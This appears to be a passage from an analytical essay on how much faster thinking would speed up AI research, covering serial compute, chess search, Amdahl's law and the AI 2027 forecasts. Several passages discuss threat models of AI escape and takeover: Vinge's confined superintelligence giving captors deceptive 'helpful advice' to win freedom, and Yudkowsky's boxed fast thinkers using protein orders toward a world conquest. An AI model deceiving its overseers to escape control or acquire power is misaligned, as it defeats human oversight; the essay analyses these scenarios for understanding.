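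*UniT* (2026) found the same tradeoff in a model that makes and edits images. Improving one image over four rounds gave results about as good as choosing the best of ten independent images, so the sequential method needed only 40% as many images. But the ten images can be made at the same time, while the four rounds have to happen in order. The paper therefore recommends the sequential method when quality matters most and the parallel one when speed does.

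This evidence supports the general argument for serial depth, but most of it comes from short problems with answers that are easy to mark. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons don't show which method a user should choose for a particular kind of task. Comparisons that use equal numbers of tokens aren't exactly even either, because each new token in a long chain requires the chip to read more stored context. And a gain from reasoning ten times as long on an exam question doesn't show that a model could use a subjective year well.

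### Superhuman coders

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, uses both speed and numbers to define one of its main milestones, the superhuman coder. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers. On average, the agents must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

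Together the agents could finish at least 900 times as many tasks as the company's engineers, if there were enough separate tasks. But they would finish a single chain of dependent tasks only 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A chain that took that engineer 60 days would take the agents two.

The definition specifies that agents finish the tasks in one-thirtieth of the time, "not necessarily that they write or 'think' at 30x the speed of humans". An agent can save time by never sleeping or by already knowing a piece of software that an engineer would have to look up. It can also lose time waiting for a program to run, and would then have to think more than 30 times as fast as a human to make up for the delay. The definition covers only coding, so people might still have to decide which experiments to run.

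Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from the tests available in early 2025 that AI agents were already about five times as fast as people, on average, at the tasks the agents could do. They expected the remaining improvements in speed and cost to add about four months to the forecast, with a range of half a month to 30 months. Most of the uncertainty was about when agents would be able to do the work at all.

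In April 2025, Lifland's central forecast was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while a group of professional forecasters expected 2033. Lifland revised the models a month later, which moved their central dates back by two years. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and had made one of the dates about nine months too early. The definition is more useful than the dates because it separates how many agents a company can run from how quickly each one finishes.

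### The slow-corporation thought experiment

It is hard to judge how much faster AI research would go if such a workforce did all of it, because most people have little intuition about researchers who work 50 times as fast as they do. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay by Greenblatt and Lifland, suggests starting with the opposite question of how much a company would lose if its researchers became 50 times slower.

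One thought experiment compares three imaginary companies that have the same total computing but very different amounts of time. It measures computing power in Nvidia H100 chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Typical of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading company after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
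| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp represents a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI systems take over the research. Its 50 years stand for one calendar year of work at 50 times human speed.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in a week. They argue that if losing that much time and staff makes research ten times slower, gaining as much should make it at least ten times faster. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be about 20 times faster. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve very little but AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

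They allow for crowding by cutting the staff only fivefold in one direction while raising it fiftyfold in the other. This amounts to a λ of 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger ones, so each change alters the pace of research by about a factor of three. By the earlier formula, AutomatedCorp's speed and numbers would make research 50 × 50^0.3, or about 160, times as fast if everything else sped up too. They guess only 20, presumably because the company has no more computing power for experiments than before.

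A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that SlowCorp is worse off than it should be, because its methods come from a world with far more researchers per chip. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and can't complete a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter found it impossible to guess by how much. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the estimate for AutomatedCorp depends on a reliable intuition about SlowCorp.

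Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several other reasons why the two changes might not match. People may need longer than a week to settle into a project, which a year would give them. Research may also need labour and computing power in a certain proportion, so that a shortage of either does more harm than a surplus does good. They doubt that this proportion matters much, because AI companies have increased their computing power more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and still benefit from more.

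Another commenter doubted that so many researchers could work together, since a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. Someone replied by granting a harsh crowding penalty, with a λ of 0.4, and calculating that 50 times as many workers would then be worth about a fivefold increase in speed. With Sequeira and Neves's average of 0.2, they would be worth little more than a twofold increase. AutomatedCorp's 50-fold speed advantage would be far larger than either, though about a factor of three comes from working around the clock.

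## Can a fast mind make up for not being a smarter one?

The researchers at AutomatedCorp are as able as the hundred best in the world, so that thought experiment can't show what speed would do for weaker minds. A well-known objection is that speed would help them very little. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) calls this the "fast thinking dog" argument, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that processing power is not a "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

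### Weak and strong superhumanity

Walsh adapted the dog example from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He thought it might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

Vinge raises the question when discussing whether people could safely lock up a superintelligent machine. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" for the captors that would incidentally lead to freedom. If the prisoner spent ten years on the plan, just over five minutes would pass for the captors.

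Vinge calls a mind that is human in quality but much faster weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be more than a faster human-level mind, though Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. He uses the dog to argue that speed alone doesn't turn weak superhumanity into strong superhumanity. Speed is still very useful in the prisoner example, since the prisoner escapes without being cleverer than the captors.

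Vinge applied the distinction to brain emulations in a mailing-list discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He argued that emulations on faster hardware would be only weakly superhuman, because they "would not become much greater within themselves", though outside observers would still see a form of superhumanity.

Vinge also doubted that a fast human mind would stay useful for long. In the 1993 essay, he guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He also guessed that any mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, though nobody has observed a mind that old. At a million times human speed, 3,000 years pass in about 26 hours. At 100 times human speed they take 30 years, so the repetition would hardly matter for a project that lasts a year or two.

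The dog example works because nothing a dog learns in one century would help it much in the next. People, however, have invented calculus, vaccines and computers since the eleventh century, though their brains have probably changed little. They could do this because they wrote down what they learned and taught it to others. So the example shows that a mind needs some minimum ability before extra time helps it much, but not that this minimum is above the human level.

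Everitt and colleagues mention two replies to Walsh. One is that a machine with powerful ways of representing problems might soon surpass people in quality of thought. That may be true, but it implies that speed alone isn't enough. The other reply, brain emulation, is better because a fast emulation would start with all of a person's abilities.

Walsh also argues that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which thinking faster may not replace. This is true of experience that comes from slow events, such as watching patients recover, but less so of reading, or of chess, where a program can play millions of practice games against itself.

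### Can a human mind understand anything?

If there is a minimum, humans may already have passed the only one that matters. Yudkowsky takes this idea from Greg Egan's 2002 novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which a "General Intelligence Theorem" guarantees that any human-level mind can think about anything thinkable. The story has many human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences, because there is no more generality to gain.

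The theorem is fictional, but Egan holds a similar view. In *interview with greg egan* (2009), he compared minds to computers. A computer is "Turing complete" if it has the small set of basic operations needed to do any calculation another computer can do, given the right program and enough memory. Egan's 1988 Amiga could therefore be programmed to do anything his 2008 iMac could, except keep up with outside events. He suspects that minds are much the same, and that although other minds may think faster or know more facts, all that have mastered abstract reasoning use the same general-purpose tools.

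The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew a similar conclusion in *The Singularity Is Far*. He agreed that a person who thought 10,000 times as fast as everyone else would be very impressive. But he argued that other people could still understand what that person did by going through it much more slowly.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Egan in his 2008 essay *Complex Novelty*. He thinks that some insights require a brain that is big enough and has the right design, and that humans are nowhere near a maximum. His example is the Rubik's cube. A person who works at one for long enough learns general ideas, such as a sequence of turns that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve the cube, let alone understand those ideas.

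### The genius on paper

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues that Turing completeness is the wrong threshold. Many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and he thinks some probably never could. Suppose one of them were immortal, never got bored, and had an endless paper tape and the right instructions. This person could carry out by hand a computer simulation of John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. The person still wouldn't understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse would also pass this threshold, as would most complex systems.

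Egan could reply that paper extends ordinary minds too, and that the person with the tape is just an extreme case of a mathematician with a notebook. Nobody can hold a 200-page proof in memory, but someone who can reliably check each line can follow a proof of any length.

But the mathematician usually knows why the next step is worth taking, while the person with the tape only follows instructions. Those instructions contain everything that made von Neumann exceptional, and someone else had to supply them. Turing completeness guarantees that a slow or simple machine can run any program, but not that it can find the program it needs, which is most of the work for a machine trying to design a better mind.

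The other difficulty is time. If Erdil's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain is right, a person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thinking. If the two minds differed only in speed, a k of 100 would still leave the person 10^13 times slower, and a k of a million would leave them a billion times slower.

Yudkowsky suggests a more demanding threshold, the ability to rewrite one's own mind so that it can represent almost any new problem in a suitable way. Humans can't do this, except in the limited sense of learning new concepts and notations. He concedes that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can imagine, but doesn't consider this strong evidence that greater powers of abstraction would be useless. People are unlikely to imagine a technology that depends on an idea they can't grasp.

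Yudkowsky ranks better-designed minds first, then larger or faster ones, and a greater number of minds last. He doesn't think sped-up humans would count as superintelligent, and points out that the species that dominates the planet doesn't have the fastest neurons. But that comparison is weak evidence about large speed-ups, because no animal has had neurons a thousand times as fast as another's.

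### What extra time buys in chess

Chess is useful for measuring the value of extra thinking time, because an experimenter can give the same program more time and count its wins. Elo ratings measure players' strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

Chess programmers have long used a rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed, or its thinking time, adds 50 to 70 Elo points. If every doubling added 60 points, a hundredfold speed-up would add about 400, enough to score 91% against the original program, and a million-fold speed-up would add about 1,200. So more speed can make a program stronger, but each equal gain in strength requires multiplying the speed by the same factor again.

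The benefit of looking further ahead also shrinks as chess programs search more deeply. In *New Self-Play Results in Computer Chess*, Ernst Heinz (2000) had the program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at search depths from 5 to 12 plies, where a ply is a single move by one player. In most of the matches, one side searched one ply deeper than the other. As both sides searched more deeply, the side with the extra ply won a smaller share of its games and drew more of them, though it lost about as often as before.

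Draws explain part of this result. Once both players make few mistakes, the better one has fewer chances to win, so the shrinking gain may partly reflect a limit in the game rather than in what a player can find with extra thought. The results also come from a program playing itself, and may not apply to a human player with more time.

The size of the search explains why depth is so expensive. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line does 35 times as much work for each extra ply. A machine a million times as fast could look fewer than four plies further:

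extra depth = log(1,000,000) / log(35) ≈ 3.9 plies

A better method can do much more than extra speed. In alpha-beta pruning, a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. It still gets the same answer as it would by searching every move to the same depth, and if it happens to look at the best moves first, it can search roughly twice as deep in the same time. A program that would otherwise reach eight plies would need to run far more than a million times faster to gain as much depth without pruning.

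Yudkowsky says that in computer chess, modern software on a ten-year-old computer beats ten-year-old software on a modern one. If computers double in speed every two years, the older software loses despite a 32-fold speed advantage. Chess is unusually favourable to speed, because the rules are simple and a program can search without waiting for anything. If better methods can outweigh a large speed advantage even in chess, they probably matter at least as much in research.

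### When language models reason for longer

Language models also tend to do better with more time, up to a point. GPT-6 Astra scored 14 index points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, an average of a little over five points for each doubling of time. Two settings aren't enough to tell whether the gain per doubling shrinks as time increases.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the "Wait" method of extending a model's reasoning in more settings. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, it raised their model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, a gain of only about two problems out of 30. The improvement levelled off after about six extensions, and forcing the model to continue too many times could send it into a repetitive loop, similar to the one Vinge expected of very old minds.

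On some tasks, longer reasoning makes the answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built several such tasks for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model has to say how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, but the question includes an irrelevant remark about the probability that the fruits are particular varieties. The longer Anthropic's Claude models reasoned, the more such details distracted them. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted, but when a problem resembled a familiar one, they tended to apply the known solution even where it didn't fit.

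In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about the students' lives. Study hours were the best predictor, and the models often relied on them at first. With longer reasoning, they gave more weight to weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Worked examples largely corrected this mistake. The models also lost focus on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, where one might expect extra time to help.

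Gema, Hägele and colleagues chose these tasks because they suspected that longer reasoning would do harm, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also don't show that speed itself is harmful, since a fast model can stop early and give its first answer sooner than a slow one. But to use its extra time well, a fast model has to recognise when more thinking has stopped helping, which depends on how capable it is.

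### Where time can replace ability

Extra time helps a weaker mind most when it has some chance of finding the answer and can easily tell when it has succeeded. The expected time to a correct result is the time to make and check one attempt, divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The same formula applies to a language model whose work someone has to check.

Suppose an attempt takes a person an hour of thought. An expert who succeeds on half of their attempts needs two hours on average if checking is instant, or four if each check takes an hour. A weaker mind that thinks 100 times as fast needs only 36 seconds per attempt, but each outside check still takes an hour.

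| Weaker mind's chance of success per attempt | Expected time with an instant check | Expected time with a one-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 months | 115 years |
| None | Never | Never |

The table assumes that attempts are independent and that the fast mind checks them one at a time. If checking is instant, the fast mind beats the expert when each attempt has a better than 1 in 200 chance of success. If each check takes an hour, that chance must be better than about 1 in 4, so the mind's speed makes up for very little.

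Natural selection shows that time can make up for a lack of ability. Yudkowsky calls evolution extremely inefficient because it works through random changes and has no foresight, but it produced the human brain. It also had a simple test, whether an organism survived and reproduced, and it tested an enormous number of different organisms at once. Vinge points out that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, because they can try out possibilities in their heads instead of in the world.

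More thinking time is a poor substitute for a missing concept. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky describes trying for months as a child to solve a Rubik's cube. When he applied a method from a library book, he discovered that someone had taken the cube apart and reassembled it in a position that can't be solved. A computer without the right concept could establish this by checking all of the roughly 2^65 positions that turns can reach, but at a billion positions per second this would take more than a thousand years. Someone who knows which features of a cube no turn can change could work it out in a few minutes.

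A fast mind that lacks a concept might still discover it by using its extra time to learn the ideas that must come first. Yudkowsky suggests, for example, that it is easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, after solving a Rubik's cube. More time wouldn't help a mind that could never form the concept, but an observer watching a mind fail couldn't easily tell whether more time would help.

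For some problems, running a computation can confirm one answer but not the other. The Busy Beaver problem asks for the most steps a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can take before stopping, counting only machines that do stop. A fast computer can find machines that stop after a very long time, but watching a machine run can't confirm that it will never stop. In 1989, two programmers found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Mathematicians didn't prove that this was the maximum until 2024, because they first had to find arguments that the remaining machines would never stop.

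No amount of thinking can replace missing information. If two diseases are equally common and produce the same symptoms, a doctor who thinks about the symptoms for a thousand years will still give each disease a 50% chance. The doctor may think of a better test, but then has to wait for the result.

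## What keeps a fast thinker waiting?

A doctor has to wait for test results, and most jobs involve some waiting of this kind. A faster mind finishes the thinking sooner, but the laboratory, the delivery van and the colleague who has to approve the plan take as long as before. As thinking gets faster, these delays make up a larger share of the time the job takes.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic works for any job in which only one part gets faster:

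overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a report takes ten hours, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for other people. A mind that thinks 100 times as fast does the thinking in under six minutes but still waits an hour, so it finishes about nine times as fast. A mind that thinks a million times as fast would still finish slightly less than ten times as fast.

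The 5.6-fold gain that Er reports for OpenAI's Ultrafast service is a real case. It comes from July 2026, when Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol at standard and Ultrafast speeds on GDPval, a benchmark of professional office work. Putting that gain and the advertised 14-fold increase in output speed into the formula gives

5.6 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/14), so p ≈ 0.88

If we take these figures at face value, about 88% of the original time went into generating tokens and 12% into everything else, such as running programs. Faster output doesn't shorten that 12%, so it could make the tasks at most about 8.7 times as fast. On a task that took 20 minutes at standard speed, Ultrafast would cut token generation from 17.7 minutes to 1.3 but leave the other 2.3 minutes unchanged.

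Cerebras sells the hardware and ran the test itself. A bigger problem for this calculation is that 14 is a peak figure, and the average gain on these tasks may have been smaller.

| Average speed-up in generating tokens | Share of original time spent generating tokens | Highest possible overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 14 times | 88% | 8.7 times |
| 10 times | 91% | 11 times |
| 7 times | 96% | 24 times |
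| 5.6 times | 100% | No limit |

The true ceiling is therefore probably above 8.7. If tokens arrived only 5.6 times as fast on average, these tasks had no fixed part. Working out how much faster an AI agent could get requires a log of where its time goes, and Cerebras has not published one.

Cerebras also timed Ultrafast on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Ultrafast was therefore seven times as fast on the exam, though Er puts its output speed at 11 times Fable's. Amdahl's law may not fully explain the difference between those two ratios, because these were different models and one may have written more than the other.

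### A fixed delay in the loop

In a speed explosion, the same problem recurs in every round. Suppose each new generation of chips in the original four-year series also needs half a year of manufacturing and testing, however fast its designers think.

| Doubling | Thinking | Manufacturing and testing | Time since the start | How long the wait is in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 6 months | 2.5 years | 6 months |
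| 2nd | 1 year | 6 months | 4 years | 1 year |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 2 years |
| 4th | 3 months | 6 months | 5.75 years | 4 years |
| 10th | about 34 hours | 6 months | about 9 years | 256 years |

Ten doublings take about nine years instead of four. By the tenth, thinking takes less than 1% of the round, and doubling the researchers' speed would save 17 hours out of six months. As with the three-month delay considered earlier, there is no explosion, because growth ends up exponential, here with speed doubling every six months.

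The model assumes that the researchers do nothing useful while they wait. At 32 times human speed, a six-month wait gives them 16 subjective years, enough to design eight more doublings at two years each. If they could complete all eight designs on paper and build only the last, one round in the factory would make them 256 times as fast as before. The waits would then limit them much less. Speed would still be finite at every date, but it would grow faster than any exponential.

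Real engineers can't skip ahead like this for long, because they usually learn something from the first chips off the line that they need for the next design. The length of the delay therefore depends on how many doublings need a physical test of the one before. The table is about right if every doubling does, but far too pessimistic if researchers need only one test for every eight doublings.

Suppose the researchers also find ways to speed up manufacturing, so that each wait is a tenth shorter than the last. The waits of 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.9 months and so on then add up to five years. With four years of thinking, that makes nine years, in which the machines could complete an unlimited number of doublings instead of ten. Shortening each wait by 10% would be enough in theory to bring the explosion back, but the explosion would stop once the waits reached some physical minimum, such as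 the time it takes to etch and cool a wafer.

### Instruments and experiments

Outside chip design, the delays come mainly from instruments and experiments. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper considers the objection that sensors and mechanical hands have improved more slowly than computers, so if both trends continued, ever-faster researchers would end up waiting for clumsy robots to carry out their experiments. Particle physicists already wait years for accelerators, and astronomers wait for telescopes. Yudkowsky says astronomers who thought twice as fast would probably just be twice as frustrated about telescope time.

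Yudkowsky concludes that most fields, unlike astronomy, are limited more by researchers than by instruments. Many laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. If equipment were the scarce resource, they would keep it running, as observatories and accelerators do.

This is a good argument about science at its present speed, but it applies only to modest speedups. A laboratory that uses its equipment 40 hours a week could get just over four times as much use out of it by never closing. Researchers who thought four times as fast might therefore gain almost the full benefit, but those who thought 100 times as fast would soon be in the astronomers' position. Some equipment is also already in use after hours, since a culture can grow or a furnace can cool without anyone in the building.

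Yudkowsky next replies that the trend in instruments reflects what people have been willing to pay for. Nobody can buy a faster brain for a researcher, so there has been little reason to build instruments that outpace human brains. If researchers sped up and instruments limited their progress, faster instruments would be worth much more and investment would move towards them.

A laboratory can also save time by spending more money to run experiments in parallel. Suppose an engineer wants to know which of 1,024 temperature settings is the first to ruin a material, and each test takes a week. Testing the middle setting and halving the range each time takes ten tests and ten weeks. With 31 furnaces, the engineer can cut the range to 32 settings in the first week and find the answer in the second, using 62 tests. With 1,023 furnaces, the search takes one week. A laboratory with plenty of money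 and very fast researchers would often choose one of the faster plans, but it would still have to wait the week that a single test takes.

Yudkowsky concedes that moving the investment doesn't guarantee fast progress, because new instruments take much longer to build than a program takes to rewrite. He compares the effect to delayed neutrons in a nuclear reactor. A small, slow part of a loop can set the pace of the whole if the loop can't grow without it. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. The chain reaction needed them to keep growing, so it doubled only every two minutes. If it had grown at the same rate per generation without them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

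But he prefers to imagine a whole civilisation of fast thinkers locked in a box with slow internet access, and he rejects the picture of a fast mind as a spirit trapped in a statue, able to think but not to act. These thinkers would extract all they could from existing data before asking for more, and would use their few outside actions to gain faster ones. In a footnote, he imagines an AI complaining that its four-day conquest of the world included a 20,000-year wait for proteins it had ordered, which implies a speed-up factor k of around 1.8 million.

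Yudkowsky's main example of a shortcut involves proteins. An AI that could predict how they fold might email a design to a company that makes proteins to order, then use the results to build tiny machines that make better machines. Some of these companies already delivered within 72 hours when he was writing. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold became able to predict the structures of most single proteins quite accurately, because biologists had spent decades measuring structures it could learn from. That supports Yudkowsky's point about how much a fast thinker could get out of existing data. But the molecular factories that he thought likely to follow "very soon thereafter" have not appeared. He had a much more capable AI in mind, so this doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that predicting the structure was a smaller part of the job than he thought.

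Yudkowsky also expected an AI to avoid slow steps where it could, by improving its own program or spreading onto existing computers rather than waiting for a factory to make new chips. He had come to doubt that hardware speed would be a key factor in an intelligence explosion. The slow-internet comparison is more useful than the statue, but it doesn't specify how slow the connection is, which varies enormously between fields.

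### A field that needs only thought

Yudkowsky puts theoretical mathematics at the opposite extreme from astronomy, describing it as limited only by how fast its researchers think. If he is right, AI should have the fewest delays in mathematics, and the field has progressed far faster in 2026 than in earlier years. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The new pace of 64 a year is at least 68 times the average for those 34 years.

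That is not a measurement of k. Leading models produced roughly 50 tokens per second in early 2024, and the standard versions still do, but they can now do more with those tokens. As djbinder recounts, the headline news in mid-2025 was that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for schoolchildren. By November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Running the 2025 models much faster would probably not have produced that proof, so most of the change came from ability.

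Running many attempts at once also shortens the wait. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, including special cases of some, after giving its model about 4,000 to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each solution used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. If the failures used as much as the successes, trying all 4,000 one after another would have taken 12,000 hours, or about 16 months. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the results came in a matter of weeks, which means that many attempts must have run in parallel.

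The three hours aren't a reliable measure of serial speed either. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert them into 1 to 20 million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a single chain would take between five and a half hours and four and a half days to produce that many, so the model was either producing tokens faster or following several lines of thought at the same time. Nobody had solved these problems before, so there is also no human time to compare with the three hours.

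Still, the results fit Yudkowsky's view of the field in one respect. thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI mostly gave the model a single prompt per problem. A capable enough model could get from the question to a proof without waiting for outside data or experiments. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 88 hours.

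Understanding the proofs will take people longer. Many of the October papers run to more than 100 pages, and Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to work out exactly what the breakthroughs are. Settling a conjecture may require only thinking, but adding to what mathematicians know also requires a lot of human reading, which hasn't got much faster.

In physics, a fast thinker may have to wait for experiments. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One chain at 50 tokens per second would take three months to write that much. According to the article, physics is harder to automate because several theories may all be consistent, and only an experiment can decide between them. That is true of physics in general, but the failed attempt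 is poor evidence for it, because the model may not have found even one satisfactory theory to test.

### More code, few more releases

In software development, where people remain in the middle of the process, AI has increased coding activity much more than the amount of software released. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to Eastwood's summary in *AI boosts worker productivity*, tools that complete code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

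The researchers attribute the gap to steps that people still do by hand, such as reviewing changes, testing, and deciding when a product is ready. Tools that write code quickly only give reviewers more code to check.

The gap between 180% and 30% is a little misleading, because the researchers didn't estimate how agents working on their own, which are designed not to release software, affect releases. It is fairer to compare the 140% increase in coding from the first two kinds of tool with the 30% increase in releases. If coding became 2.4 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding was originally about 40% of the work of a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 65%.

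That calculation assumes that more code means faster coding, which is doubtful. AI tools may write longer programs than the job needs, or help developers write something they couldn't have written before. An agent working alongside the developer also adds a second worker, not just speed. So the study, like the results in mathematics, mixes the effects of speed with those of greater ability and more workers. It is better evidence that human steps delay releases than of how much faster anyone thinks.

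Downloads and reviews didn't rise to match the number of new apps either. Users have limited time to try new software, and that would be true even if AI did every step of making it. But Yudkowsky's reply about investment may apply within the companies. Demirer recommends moving people and AI tools to the late stages where work piles up, and the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of those bottlenecks. The figures come from workflows designed before AI could write most of the code, so the gap may narrow as companies redesign them.

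### A century of research in a few years

Amdahl's law also matters a great deal for forecasts of AI research. *AI 2027*, which defines the superhuman coder, estimates how long human researchers would need to reach three further milestones without more computing power. The first is an AI that can do the best human researcher's job, the second is vastly better at AI research, and the third is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The central estimates for the three stages are 3.4, 19 and 95 years, or more than a century in total. *AI 2027* forecasts that the work will take only a few years because AI will speed up research 5-fold at the start of the first stage, 25-fold at the start of the second, 250-fold at the start of the third and 2,000-fold by the end.

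Steve Newman objects in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that speed-ups this large require practically every part of the research to get faster. Besides designing and running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, manage training runs, and work out how to test models and check that they are safe. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. A 250-fold speed-up is impossible if even 0.4% of the work stays at its old pace, and a 2,000-fold speed-up is impossible if even 0.05% does.

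*Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion under the essay, makes the same point with an example. Suppose AI is far better than people at 150 research activities, moderately better at another 40, and not much help with the remaining ten. If those ten make up at least 1% of the work, AI can't make research more than 100 times as fast.

How much this delays the forecast depends on the size of the slow part. The table applies Amdahl's law to the three stages, holding the speed-up constant within each stage at its starting value.

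| Share of the work that stays at human speed | 3.4-year stage | 19-year stage | 95-year stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 1% | 0.7 years | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 2.6 years | 9.8 years | 13 years |

If 1% of the work cannot be sped up, the overall speed-up is capped at 100, but the added time is only a little over a year. If 10% cannot be sped up, the added time is more than a decade, nearly all of it in the last stage. The objection is therefore much stronger against the 2,000-fold figure than against the general idea that a century's work could be done in a few years, unless a substantial part of AI research is hard to automate.

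The forecast includes an answer to Amdahl's law. Suppose researchers spend half their time setting up and running experiments, and AI can't speed that up at all. Progress could still exceed the twofold gain that the law seems to allow if AI chose much better experiments, because researchers would need fewer of them. This is correct in principle, since Amdahl's law assumes that the work to be done stays the same. Newman replies that doing one activity better can't make up for slowness in all the others, and that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

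In the comments, one of the forecasters said that the estimates already allowed for bottlenecks, and another commenter explained how. AI reaches the AI researcher milestone only when it can compete with the best human experts at practically every part of the job, except perhaps vision. On that reading, an AI that is brilliant at 190 activities and useless at ten hasn't reached the milestone yet. Newman accepted that much of his argument about Amdahl's law had rested on a misunderstanding of the milestones. His objection then becomes a reason to expect the milestones later. Once AI has reached them, by definition no steps still need a human, and the main remaining wait is for the computers.

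### Does AI research wait for computing power?

The same commenter thought Newman had missed this problem. The commenter expected mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast if each of the 1,000 best mathematicians were copied a billion times and all the copies ran at 1,000 times human speed, and pointed out that Newman's arguments would apply to mathematicians as much as to AI researchers. AI researchers differ in that they need computers for experiments as well as for thinking.

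Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls limited computing power one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving AI algorithms on existing hardware. A researcher with a new idea for training models has to train some to find out whether it works. If all of the company's chips are busy, thinking faster only adds to the experiments waiting to run. Greenblatt and Lifland's slow-corporation estimates, in which a vastly larger and faster workforce speeds up research only 20-fold, also make sense only if computing power is a serious limit.

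The dispute turns on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with an equation for how quickly a company improves its algorithms:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- A is the quality of the algorithms.
- K is the computing power available for research, and L is the amount of cognitive labour, human and AI.
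- F combines the two into a total research effort.
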